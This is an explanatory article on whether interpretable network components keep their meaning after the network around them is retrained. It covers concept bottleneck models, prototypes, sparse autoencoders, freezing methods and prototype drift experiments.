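# Whether interpretable components keep their meaning when the network around them is retrained

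## Pinned components and what it means for them to survive

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a species, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's weights, which determine what each layer computes, so that its outputs match known answers more closely. The numbers an input produces inside the network are called activations, and most of them mean nothing to a human reader. Some networks contain a part that people can read, such as a layer whose units stand for named concepts, a set of stored examples, or a dictionary of features that researchers have named by inspecting the inputs that activate them.

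People want interpretable components so that they can check why a network gave an answer, and sometimes correct it. But after someone has interpreted a network, developers usually train it further on new data, add categories, or train it towards a new goal. As a precaution, they can hold an interpretable component fixed while the rest of the network changes, which makes it a *pinned component*. Whether its name still fits after retraining depends on what could still change and on how we define "fits".

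### Encoder, component and head

A network that names the species of a bird in a photograph might have one unit that stands for "striped wing". The unit's value is near 1 when the bird has a striped wing and near 0 otherwise. The layers before the unit make up the *encoder*, which turns pixels into the activations the unit receives. The layers after the unit make up the *head*, which outputs the species name.

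The striped-wing unit is an invented example, but it resembles real ones. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. It writes the network as ŷ = f(g(x)), where g computes the concept values from the photograph x, and f computes the prediction ŷ from those values. Here g covers the encoder and the component together, and f is the head. Because f receives only the concept values, the photograph can affect the prediction only through them. Many networks are less strict. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) writes the looser kind as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ is the concept values and ψ(x) is a further, unlabelled summary of the photograph. Any such route around the component is a *side channel*.

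A *concept bottleneck model*, the type Koh and colleagues study, has a readable layer trained on concept labels. The developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to have one unit per concept, and adds a training term that pulls each unit's output towards the label for its concept.

*Prototypes* get their meaning from patches of training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) describes ProtoPNet, a bird classifier in which the component is a set of stored vectors, ten per species. The network compares each vector with every patch of the encoder's output and passes the head a score for the closest match. At set points in training, the developers replace each vector with the encoder's output for the nearest patch of a training image of the same species. Anyone can then look up that patch and see, for instance, a striped wing.

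A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate model that researchers train on the recorded activations of an existing network. It rewrites each activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for blue plumage. People choose that name after training, by looking at the image patches that activate the feature most. The SAE doesn't affect the activations that reach the network's head unless researchers put its output back into the network.

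### What a pin fixes and what it leaves free

The simplest way to pin a component is to freeze its weights. The component then keeps the same rule for turning incoming activations into a value, while the encoder and the head continue to train. A developer can also freeze the encoder, so that each photograph produces the same component value as before and only the head can change. However, the network can then no longer learn new visual features below the component.

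A component can also be pinned with labels. An extra term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces, grows whenever the striped-wing unit's value departs from a human label. This freezes no weights, so the encoder, the component and the head can all change, provided that the unit's value stays near the label on photographs that have one. As Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this condition requires the component to carry everything about its concept but doesn't limit what else it carries. In the worst case, the component could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the condition.

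Penalties and projections act on the activations themselves, so the interpretable component is usually a direction in a layer, such as the difference between the average activation for birds with striped wings and the average for birds without. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write the penalised objective as L = R + λω, where R is the ordinary task loss, ω measures how far the network violates some rule about the concept, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The rule might be that the head's output should not change when the activation moves along the chosen direction, which is useful if developers want the classifier to ignore the landscape behind the bird. It might also be that the activations should stay close to their values before retraining.

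A projection is blunter and removes the part of each activation that lies along a chosen direction. It replaces each activation z with z − ⟨z, v⟩v, where v is the direction, scaled to length one, and ⟨z, v⟩ is the amount of z that lies along it. With a projection, or with a penalty on a single direction, every weight can remain trainable and the network can still use every other direction in the layer. A penalty of finite strength may also enforce its rule only approximately.

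### The training orders of a concept bottleneck

How much the free parts can adapt to one another depends on their training order. Koh and colleagues define three orders for concept bottleneck models. Here, c denotes the true concept labels, y the true species, L_C the error on concepts and L_Y the error on species.

*Independent* training fits the two halves separately. It chooses g to minimise the sum of L_C(g(x), c) over the training photographs, and it chooses f to minimise the sum of L_Y(f(c), y). The head therefore trains on the true concept labels, which are exactly 0 or 1, and never on the encoder's output. At test time it receives that output instead, which may be 0.7 for "striped wing", a value that never occurred in its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a trade-off in which the concepts align most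 closely with their human meaning, but the conditions of training and use don't match.

*Sequential* training fits g in the same way and then trains the head on the predicted values, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) with g held fixed. This removes the mismatch, because the head can now adjust to the encoder's typical errors. If the encoder tends to miss stripes in blurred photographs, the head can learn to give the stripes unit less weight and a more dependable unit more. Training the head does not change the encoder, however. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues point out in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that neither independent nor sequential training pushes the layers before the concepts to learn about the species.

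*Joint* training provides that incentive. It fits both halves at once by minimising the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c), so an error in naming the species sends a correction back through the head and the striped-wing unit into the encoder. The correction moves the unit's value towards whatever helps to name the species, while the concept term pulls it back towards its concept label. λ sets the balance between the two. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for the birds and 1 for grading arthritis in knee x-rays. In each case they chose the setting with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high.

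Koh and colleagues see the extra freedom as a way for the model's concepts "to be refined to improve predictive performance", but it also allows the concepts to change. Anyone who retrains the model faces the same choice. A developer who adds fifty species can refit only the head, as in sequential training, or let errors on the new species also update the encoder, as in joint training. With the joint approach, the new photographs may well lack concept labels, in which case no term in the loss keeps the unit tied to its original concept.

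### What survival means

Whatever training does not constrain tends to change. *Representation drift* is change in the activations that the same input produces as training continues. For example, the same photograph of a bird might produce different activations in the same layer in March and in June. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for changes in how a network represents a task that do not affect how well it performs the task. This narrower kind of drift is a problem here because it cannot be detected from task performance. It is also ordinary. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) notes that continued training can slowly move a network from one solution to another of similar quality.

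Suppose developers retrain the bird classifier and it names species exactly as accurately as before. Whether the striped-wing unit has survived depends on three separate questions, and any one of them can have a bad answer while the other two have good ones.

*Does the unit still respond to the same thing in the photograph?* If every species with a striped wing in this collection also has a barred tail, and no other species has one, retraining could shift the encoder so that the unit responds to the tail instead. Its value would still be correct on every photograph in the collection, it would carry no information beyond the striped-wing label, and the head would still use it. Only a bird with one mark but not the other would reveal the change. The labels can make this substitution easy. Koh and colleagues cleaned their noisy bird attributes by majority vote within each species, so if more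 than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled black-winged. Any other mark shared by the same set of species will then fit the labels just as well as the wing does.

A unit that responds to its concept may also carry other information. Suppose the unit does respond to wing stripes, but its value is 0.8 for a striped wing on one species and 0.95 for an equally striped wing on another. Rounding gives the right concept label for both birds, but the head uses the unrounded values. It used to separate the two species by bill length, and now it separates them equally well by the difference between 0.8 and 0.95. This is *leakage*, which means information that is present in a concept's predicted value but absent from its true label. Almudévar and colleagues distinguish between a component that encodes all of its concept and one that encodes only its concept, and this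 unit fails the second condition.

*Does the output still depend on the unit?* Suppose the unit responds only to wing stripes, and its value is always 0 or 1. The other units together provide enough information to identify every species, and retraining has reduced the head's weight on the striped-wing unit to zero. A person who checks the unit can learn whether the bird has striped wings, but not why the network named the species it did. Fel and colleagues similarly distinguish the information a representation encodes from the information a model relies on. Their example is a hiring model, which may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it.

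In all three cases, accuracy on species stays flat, and so does accuracy on the concept, at least on photographs like those in the collection. Developers therefore couldn't detect any of these failures from the two figures they most often report.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers therefore need other tools, most commonly the *linear probe*, a linear classifier that predicts a property from one layer's activations h by computing the weighted sum Wh + b. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers. Researchers train the probe's weights separately and block its errors from flowing back into the network, so the measurement doesn't change the network.

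After retraining, the original probe tests whether stripes still appear where they used to, while a probe refitted to the new activations tests whether stripes are linearly readable anywhere in the layer. If the original fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information has moved. If both fail and a nonlinear classifier succeeds, it has changed form. Fel and colleagues arrange their tests in this order, then go on to other layers and other models. More powerful classifiers need more caution, since they can find patterns that the network never encoded in any useful sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes one safeguard, which is to fit the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's.

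Probes can help answer the first two questions. For instance, a researcher can fit a probe to the striped-wing unit's value alone and see whether it predicts the species better than the true striped-wing label would. Probes cannot settle the third question because, as Barez and colleagues stress, a layer can hold information that no later computation uses.

Testing whether a component affects the output as its name implies requires an *intervention*, which means setting the component's value by hand and watching how the output changes. For example, if the network mistakes a bird for a plain-winged species, a birdwatcher who sees stripes on its wings can set the wing-stripe unit to "present", and the head recomputes its answer. Koh and colleagues point out that this changes the model's value for the concept, not the actual bird, so it tests the model rather than any claim about birds.

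In the sequential and joint bird models, the head receives raw scores, which an S-shaped function converts into probabilities. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would require an infinite score, so Koh and colleagues set the score to the 5th percentile of its training values for "absent" and the 95th for "present". With an SAE, Stevens and colleagues rewrite the activation as features, change one feature, and convert the result back into an activation. They then add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen feature differs when they compare outputs.

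A researcher can also delete a concept's direction with the projection formula given earlier. If the species predictions get worse, the deleted information mattered. If they don't, Barez and colleagues warn that the network may still use the concept, because it may have a second copy elsewhere. A side channel causes the same problem, because the head may still infer stripes from the photograph after someone has set the unit to "absent".

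Interventions also assume that the concept alone determines the unit's value, an assumption Almudévar and colleagues single out. The unit that outputs 0.8 for one striped species and 0.95 for another violates it. A birdwatcher who sets the unit to 0.95 means only that the wing has stripes, but the value also signals the second species to the head. If the prediction changes, she learns that it depends on the unit, but not whether it depends on the stripes.

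## Why freezing a component's weights does not freeze its meaning

Freezing a component's weights fixes how it computes a value from the encoder's output. But the component's name describes how that value relates to the original photograph, which also depends on the encoder. If the encoder changes, the frozen component can produce a value that tracks something other than what it is named for.

### Swapping two units

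For example, a small bird classifier might have a frozen component with two units, "stripe" and "red". The component is an identity layer, so each unit outputs the number it receives. For one photograph, the encoder sends 0.9 to the stripe unit and 0.2 to the red unit, because the bird has clear stripes and very little red. The head calculates one species' score using a weight of 2 for stripe and 1 for red, which gives 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0.

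Now suppose retraining swaps the encoder's two outputs and the head's two weights. The stripe unit receives 0.2 and the red unit receives 0.9. The score is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.0, the same as before, and every other photograph's score is also unchanged. The component's weights have not changed, but its "stripe" unit now has the value 0.2 for a bird with clear stripes.

Interventions also have the wrong effect after retraining. Before retraining, a birdwatcher who set the stripe unit to 1 would have raised the score slightly, to 2.2. After retraining, the same correction raises it to 2.8, the score the old network would have given if she had set "red" to 1.

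Let g be the encoder, f the head, and A any invertible transformation, meaning one that another transformation A⁻¹ can exactly reverse. If retraining changes the encoder's output from g(x) to A g(x), and the head now applies A⁻¹ first, then f(A⁻¹A g(x)) = f(g(x)). The predictions and the task loss stay the same, so the loss does not favour the original arrangement over the new one. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) shows this for a network of two linear layers, where A can be any rotation, so a single unit could represent any feature without affecting the output.

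When a component does more than copy its input, the layers after it can undo fewer changes to that input. Many layers apply a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Swapping two units before this step has the same effect as swapping them afterwards, so the head can still undo a swap. But a rotation mixes the units and can make a positive value negative, which the ReLU then sets to zero. Brown and colleagues tested rotations on an image classifier with 92% accuracy. They rotated a layer at random before its ReLU, froze it, and retrained the layers after it, which could not recover the lost accuracy. When they did this to one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if those layers had kept random weights.

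A pinned component already has names for its concepts, so reordering the concepts makes those names wrong, even if the head undoes the reordering. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) counts a model reordered in this way as having the intended concepts. That makes sense in the paper's setting, where the concepts have no labels during training and users work out afterwards which unit is which.

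### Whether training would make such a change

Training may not produce a swap even though the loss permits one, because training moves in small steps from the network's current weights. With only two linear units, any gradual linear path from the original arrangement to the swapped one passes through a point where the two units together encode only one number. The head can't separate stripes from red at that point, so the loss would normally rise.

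A gradual rotation does not face that barrier. Rotating the pair (0.9, 0.2) by 30 degrees changes the stripe unit's value to 0.68 and the red unit's to 0.62. At 90 degrees, the values are −0.2 and 0.9. The head can undo the rotation at every angle, so the score can stay at 2.0 while the name "stripe" becomes less and less accurate.

Ordinary training noise can move a network among equally good solutions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) models the sense of smell with a small network that learns from randomly sampled examples, which makes each update slightly noisy. Even after training was complete, the noise kept moving the representations in roughly a random walk among solutions with the same minimal loss, with no measurable change in performance. This was a toy model with nothing frozen, but the mechanism only requires many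 equally good solutions.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can compute the same function with a great many different sets of weights. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector h that each layer reads from and adds to. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows how a rotation Q of that vector can cancel. If h becomes hQ, and each matrix W that reads it becomes QᵀW, then (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, so every later computation receives the same numbers. Only the normalization step between the stream and the matrices could prevent this. *ARO* (2026) points out that RMSNorm, a common kind of normalization, gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it. A transformer with RMSNorm therefore computes exactly the same function if all the matrices that read from or add to the stream rotate together.

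*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) measures how much this freedom matters in practice by comparing nine small language models that have the same design but started from different random weights. Their residual streams differed by roughly a random rotation. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would have, but after a single corrective rotation it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. A fixed dictionary of sparse features is affected by how far fine-tuning rotates the stream, which may be far less than this because fine-tuning starts from existing weights.

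### Cutting the paths into a frozen core

The surest protection is to freeze the encoder too, but then the encoder learns nothing new. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training*, freeze the earliest layers to save computation. Frozen early layers always produce the same output for the same image, so a developer can store those outputs and discard the layers for the rest of training.

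*Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (Mobahi and Bartlett, 2026) presents a method for compressing networks that estimates how much each unit contributes. Its fine-tuning method, DEFT, uses these estimates to divide every layer into a frozen core of strong contributors and a trainable group of weak ones. Mobahi and Bartlett argue that freezing the core alone fails, because updates to the trainable units change the activations that flow into it. DEFT therefore sets every connection from a trainable unit to a core unit to zero and keeps it there. Connections from core units to trainable units remain, so the trainable units can still use what the core computes.

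Their proof that the core's outputs then stay fixed works layer by layer. The input image does not depend on the weights, and core units in the first layer have frozen weights, so their outputs for that image stay the same. Core units in the second layer receive those unchanged outputs, plus signals from trainable units multiplied by zero, so their outputs also stay the same. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. Cutting the connections does change the core's outputs once, at the start, by an amount that depends on how much the trainable units contributed. The proof also assumes that no fixed shortcut carries a trainable unit's output past the cut and into the core.

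According to *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026), a frozen core is certain to keep its computation only if every path from a trainable parameter into the core has been cut and the normalization statistics, which rescale the activations, stay the same.

Aguilar tested the condition on VGG-8, an eight-layer image classifier, by training it to sort photographs into 20 categories from the CIFAR-100 collection and then retraining it to read house-number digits from the SVHN collection. Across 20 such transfers, Aguilar froze 40% or 70% of the units and either cut or kept the paths into them. Aguilar chose which units to freeze using DEFT's selection, a random draw, or a new score called *removal-value*.

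Removal-value starts from a unit's capacity c, which is the length of its outgoing weight vector multiplied by the root mean square of its activation. A unit has high capacity if it is often strongly active and its outgoing weights are large. The score is Nc/(E − c), where N is the number of units in the layer and E is their total capacity, so it roughly compares the unit with the average of the others. DEFT uses the same kind of score but computes it when each unit comes up for deletion in one particular sequence, whereas removal-value approximates the average over all possible sequences.

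| Units frozen | Selection rule | Old-task accuracy, paths cut | Old-task accuracy, paths kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Random | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 40% | DEFT | 13.9% | 6.2% |
| 40% | Removal-value | 18.5% | 6.7% |
| 70% | Random | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 70% | DEFT | 52.1% | 5.1% |
| 70% | Removal-value | 57.3% | 5.6% |

Accuracy on the new digits was between 80% and 83% in every row. Guessing among 20 categories gives 5%, so freezing even 70% of the units preserved almost none of the old skill while the paths were open. Once Aguilar cut the paths, freezing the same units preserved most of it, if they were well chosen. In a separate run, networks kept 62.8% when everything except the final classifier was frozen.

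Mobahi and Bartlett measure old-task accuracy by putting the original classifier back on top of the retrained network and restoring the original normalization statistics, a protocol that Aguilar follows. The old classifier was fitted to what each unit used to mean, so it works much like a linear probe fitted before retraining. If units swap meanings, it makes errors that a retrained head would have avoided. A score near 5% therefore means that the frozen units no longer supply what the old classifier needs. It doesn't show whether the information was destroyed or whether a refitted probe could still find it.

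### Why a transformer keeps the paths open

In a transformer, no one can isolate a frozen unit just by deleting a few connections. Aguilar writes the input to a feed-forward unit, one of the units that process each position in the text separately, as

a = s⟨w ⊙ g, h⟩, with h = e + Σ(A_k + M_k) + A_ℓ.

Here w is the unit's incoming weights, g is the normalization's learned scale, s is its rescaling factor, and h is the residual stream. The stream is the sum of the word's initial vector e, the attention and feed-forward outputs A_k and M_k of every earlier block, and the attention output A_ℓ of the unit's own block. Freezing w fixes only that term, so if training changes any of the others, the unit receives a different input for the same text.

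Aguilar measured the sources of these changes in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Attention accounted for about 49% of the disturbance to the frozen units, trainable feed-forward units for 27%, and frozen units in earlier blocks for 24%. The weights of those earlier units had stayed the same, but their inputs had changed, so their outputs changed too and altered the inputs to frozen units in later blocks.

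Cutting only some of the connections into a component did little to prevent forgetting in an experiment on DINOv3, an image transformer. Aguilar retrained the model to recognize three-dimensional shapes, using settings that would cause heavy forgetting. Before retraining, it classified 72.8% of photographs correctly. After retraining with a DEFT core, its accuracy was 4.4% when the feed-forward connections into the core were cut and 3.0% when they remained. The residual stream was open in both cases.

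Since the paths stay open, Aguilar's alternative is to limit how much training disturbs what flows along them. The method freezes all of the attention weights, then freezes the individual feed-forward weights whose updates would do the most damage. The *drift-value* score estimates that damage. For the weight that connects input j to output i of a layer, it is

π_ij = r_i² E[x_j²].

If training changes this weight by a small amount δ, output i changes by δx_j, where x_j is the value of input j. E[x_j²] is the average square of that input over some sample text, so a weight on an input that is often large gets a high score. The other factor, r_i², estimates how strongly a change in output i affects the block's output through the activation function and the next layer's weights. Multiplying the two gives the expected squared change in the block's output for an update of standard size. Aguilar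 assumes that all updates are about equally large and that their signs are independent, so the expected squared changes from different weights add up. The weight's current value does not appear in the formula because the change in output depends on how far the weight moves, not on where it started.

For the main test, Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts over 40 passes through the data, then recorded its lowest accuracy on three older multiple-choice benchmarks. Guessing gives about 0.25. The model scored 0.577 before training and 0.263 after training with nothing frozen. With only attention frozen, it scored 0.356. Also freezing a random 35.2% of the feed-forward weights raised accuracy to 0.426, and choosing the same number of weights by drift-value raised it to 0.502. The model learned about 99% of the new facts in each case. Choosing the weights by the empirical Fisher, an older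 score based on gradients, gave an accuracy of 0.511, too close to the drift-value result for Aguilar to separate the two methods.

The model still lost accuracy when only attention was frozen. Drift-value selection recovered about two-thirds of that loss, but even the best selection fell short of the original model.

### Accuracy is not the same as a name

These experiments measure whether a network keeps its old skills, and Aguilar did not check whether any particular unit's name still fit. In the VGG-8 test, a swapped unit would at least lower accuracy, because the old classifier is restored. The language-model test can miss such changes, because later layers can retrain along with earlier ones, and any change they undo leaves benchmark accuracy the same. Falling accuracy isn't proof that a given name no longer fits either, since a model can lose a skill for reasons unrelated to that unit.

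Drift-value also does not measure whether a weight carries a concept. When Aguilar computed it from random tokens, the model retained 0.503, compared with 0.500 for English text in the same comparison. A developer who wanted to protect a "stripe" unit would need another way to find the weights it depends on.

The size of the losses also depends on the training settings. For Qwen3-1.7B, Aguilar chose a learning rate (the size of each training step) high enough to strain retention. At half that rate, the model kept 0.405 with nothing frozen instead of 0.263. The effect is even clearer in VGG-8. With nothing frozen and one-twentieth of the learning rate used for the frozen cores, it learned the digits equally well and kept 32.6% of old-task accuracy. This is more than any 40% core in the table kept, including those with their incoming paths cut. Gentler retraining should therefore cause less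 drift than the headline figures suggest, though drift still reaches a frozen unit by the same route.

### Tests of what the units respond to

Brown and colleagues trained one image network, then trained a second with the first network's early blocks frozen in place and everything above them starting from new random weights. Freezing just two blocks made the later units of the two networks match noticeably better. The matching procedure allows units to change places, so it would miss a swap. But the researchers also connected the lower layers of one network directly to the upper layers of the other, with no translation between them, and freezing reduced the error of the combined network too. Frozen layers below a unit therefore seem to constrain what the unit comes to represent, even when the unit itself is trainable.

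The opposite arrangement places new trainable parts below frozen layers. For example, developers can connect an image encoder to a text-only language model by training a small adapter between them, without changing the language model. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reports that Schwettmann and colleagues did this in 2023 and found neurons deep in the frozen model that responded consistently to particular visual concepts. These neurons also affected the model's captions, so the later layers were using them.

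The match between images and text features is weaker near the input. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) used sparse autoencoders fitted to the frozen language model to test whether images activated features with fitting descriptions. Images and features aligned only in the middle and later layers. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) found a similar progression in GLM-5.2, a frozen model with 743 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.91 by layer 77 (1 means the vectors point the same way). Yet a linear probe could already separate objects from background almost perfectly at the adapter's output. This distinction was present before the frozen layers represented it in the form they use for text, so a name taken from text may not fit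 an early unit when the input is an image.

These adapters can't use the swap from the bird example, because a frozen head's weights can't be swapped back. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) makes the same point about rotations, which trainable matrices can absorb but a frozen output matrix cannot. Even so, a frozen head does not guarantee the right concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues describe a network that reads two handwritten digits and passes them to a fixed rule, which outputs whether their sum is odd. The encoder could learn to output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The rule would still give the right answer every time, but the component that is supposed to identify the digit would output 0 for an image of an 8.

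For comparison, *Flash Interpretability* (2025) looked at ordinary fine-tuning, with no weights frozen. It labelled each neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B with the token that the model's output layer most strongly associated with it, then did the same for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The label stayed the same for 75.4% of neurons, including one for "dog". By this measure, most labels can survive retraining without freezing. None of these studies froze a labelled unit, retrained the layers below it, and checked the label again. The nearest equivalents are studies of stored prototypes, whose image patches researchers can look up again after the encoder has changed.

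## What happens to prototypes when the backbone learns new classes

A prototype comes with a picture, so researchers can check whether its name still fits after retraining by looking at which part of a photograph it now responds to. Retraining can make the picture wrong because of how the picture is attached to the prototype.

### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

ProtoPNet's encoder consists of a standard image network, which researchers call the backbone, and two small added layers. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, each of which mainly describes one patch of the photograph. Each stored prototype is a vector of the same length, and the network compares a prototype p with a patch vector z using the score

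s(z, p) = log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)].

Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the vectors are identical. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2.

The head takes each prototype's highest score among the 49 patches, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results to get a total for each species. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.50 against a stored woodpecker head and 4.39 against a stored woodpecker wing. Both scores count towards the total for that species.

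Training has three stages, which developers can repeat in a cycle. In the first, they train the encoder and the prototypes together, with the head's weights fixed at 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other species. Besides the species classification error, the loss includes a term that pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and a term that pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. In the second stage, projection, they replace each prototype with a real patch vector. In the third, they refit only the head, with a penalty that shrinks its negative weights towards zero so that the model relies less on evidence that a bird does *not* look like some other species.

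### Why the picture belongs to one encoder

Before projection, a prototype is a vector learned in training that may not match any real patch. Projection sets p = g_k(x), the encoder's output at position k of a training photograph x, so the prototype can be shown as the patch at that position. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the totals for the top two species are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per species, the gap has to be more than about 14 points. The proof assumes that the encoder stays the same.

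If the encoder changes, a prototype no longer equals the encoder's output for the image patch it was projected onto. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and projection set a prototype to (0.9, 0.2), the encoder's output for a striped wing. That wing scores 9.2. After retraining, the encoder outputs (0.5, 0.6) for the same wing, which now scores only 1.4. It outputs (0.88, 0.22) for another bird's barred tail, which scores 7.0. The stored vector has not changed, but it now matches the tail better than the wing, while the explanation shown to users still displays the wing. Freezing the prototype does not prevent this, because the score also depends on the encoder's output, which retraining can still change.

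Developers who still have the training photographs can repeat the projection. This gives the prototype an accurate picture again, but the picture may now show a tail instead of a wing. Alternatively, they can run the original wing image through the new encoder and store the result, which keeps the picture but changes the vector.

Neither repair is possible without the old photographs. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for a simpler kind of prototype, the average vector of a whole class. Developers cannot recompute that average with the new encoder once the old photographs are gone.

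### How far prototypes move as species are added

In *ICICLE*, Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of change directly. They trained prototype networks with a ResNet-34 backbone on the 200 bird species, divided into four tasks learned one after another. Each task added prototypes for its own species, and the photographs from earlier tasks were no longer available. They define *interpretability concept drift* as a change between tasks in the map of a prototype's similarity to each part of an image.

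Each prototype was scored by how much the image region it highlighted just after its own task overlapped with the region it highlighted after later tasks. The score is the area common to both regions divided by the total area they cover together, so 1 means the regions are identical and 0 means they don't overlap.

| Method | What it holds in place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
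| Fine-tuning | Nothing | 0.115 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.151 |
| EWC | Weights that mattered for earlier tasks | 0.192 | 0.481 | 0.467 | 0.334 |
| LwF | The old model's outputs on new images | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.077 | 0.188 |
| LwM | Those outputs and the model's attention maps | 0.332 | 0.312 | 0.322 | 0.325 |
| ICICLE | Similarities to old prototypes | 0.705 | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.728 |

Task 1 counts most in the means because its prototypes went through three later tasks. After plain fine-tuning, a typical prototype highlighted a mostly different region from its original one. General-purpose methods against forgetting raised the overlap to at most a third, while ICICLE's penalty on the prototypes themselves raised it to almost three-quarters.

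However, the drift in these networks came with a loss of accuracy that ordinary testing would have revealed. Accuracy on the first task's species fell below 1% with fine-tuning and to 17% with LwF. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder, because the old prototypes could move during later tasks, though Rymarczyk and colleagues attribute the falling scores of old prototypes mostly to changes in the backbone.

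Overlap also measures only where a prototype responds. If a prototype switched from responding to a wing's stripes to responding to the same wing's colour, its overlap could stay at 1.

### A penalty with a moving reference

ICICLE's penalty compares the current model with a copy saved just before the current task. Let s_old(i, j) be the similarity that the saved copy computes between an old prototype and the patch in row i and column j of a new photograph, and let s_new(i, j) be the current model's value. Rymarczyk and colleagues define interpretability concept drift (ICD) and the penalty L_IR as

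ICD = average over i, j of |s_old(i, j) − s_new(i, j)|

L_IR = Σ S_ij |s_old(i, j) − s_new(i, j)|.

The mask S_ij is 1 for the patches most similar to the prototype and 0 for all others. In the main experiments, it selected only the most similar of the 49 patches, so the network could still change how it represented the rest of the photograph.

Holding the patches' similarities to the prototypes fixed gave an average accuracy of 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for fixed distances from the prototypes and 50.7% for fixed patch vectors. Fixed similarities leave more room for learning because the logarithm in the similarity function is steep close to a prototype and nearly flat far away, so distant patches can move a long way without much penalty.

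Because the old photographs are gone, the penalty can only use photographs of new species. It can keep a wing prototype responding the same way to the new birds' wings, but it doesn't measure the prototype's response to the bird it came from. The saved copy is also replaced before each task, so if a prototype drifts a little during the second task, its drifted response becomes the target for the third.

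*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) identifies this problem in methods based on saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. It studies *explanation drift*, in which a model stays accurate but starts to rely on different features, such as the foliage behind a bird instead of its beak. If developers save the model's saliency maps after it has drifted and then train it to preserve them, they preserve the mistake too. The paper did not test prototype networks, but ICICLE's penalty also takes its targets from the model's own earlier state.

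The alternative, C³L, gets its main targets from outside the classifier. A language model lists visible attributes for each class, such as "curved beak", and a segmentation model marks where they appear in 1,000 stored photographs. The training loss rewards the classifier for relying on those regions. On the bird data with a ResNet-18, the saliency maps overlapped human-annotated regions by 58.8%, compared with 52.6% for RRR, an earlier method that preserves the model's own maps. Final accuracy was 79.7%, compared with RRR's 72.2%. The overlap shows that the classifier used more of the annotated regions, but not that any individual part kept its role. C³L also needs stored photographs, while ICICLE does not.

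### The price of a fixed backbone

Freezing the backbone and the old prototypes preserves every old similarity map exactly, so ICICLE's drift is worthwhile only if the network learns better. The table gives the accuracy that Rymarczyk and colleagues report after all four tasks, when the network is given the task each photograph belongs to.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
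| Frozen backbone | 80.6% | 46.2% | 51.7% | 45.5% |
| ICICLE | 52.3% | 66.3% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.7% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 75.9% |

The frozen network was 28 percentage points more accurate than ICICLE on the first task's species and about 19 to 27 points less accurate on the others. ICICLE had the higher average accuracy, at 65.4% against 56.0%. When the task was not given and the networks had to choose among all 200 species, ICICLE averaged 35.0% and the frozen network averaged 30.9%.

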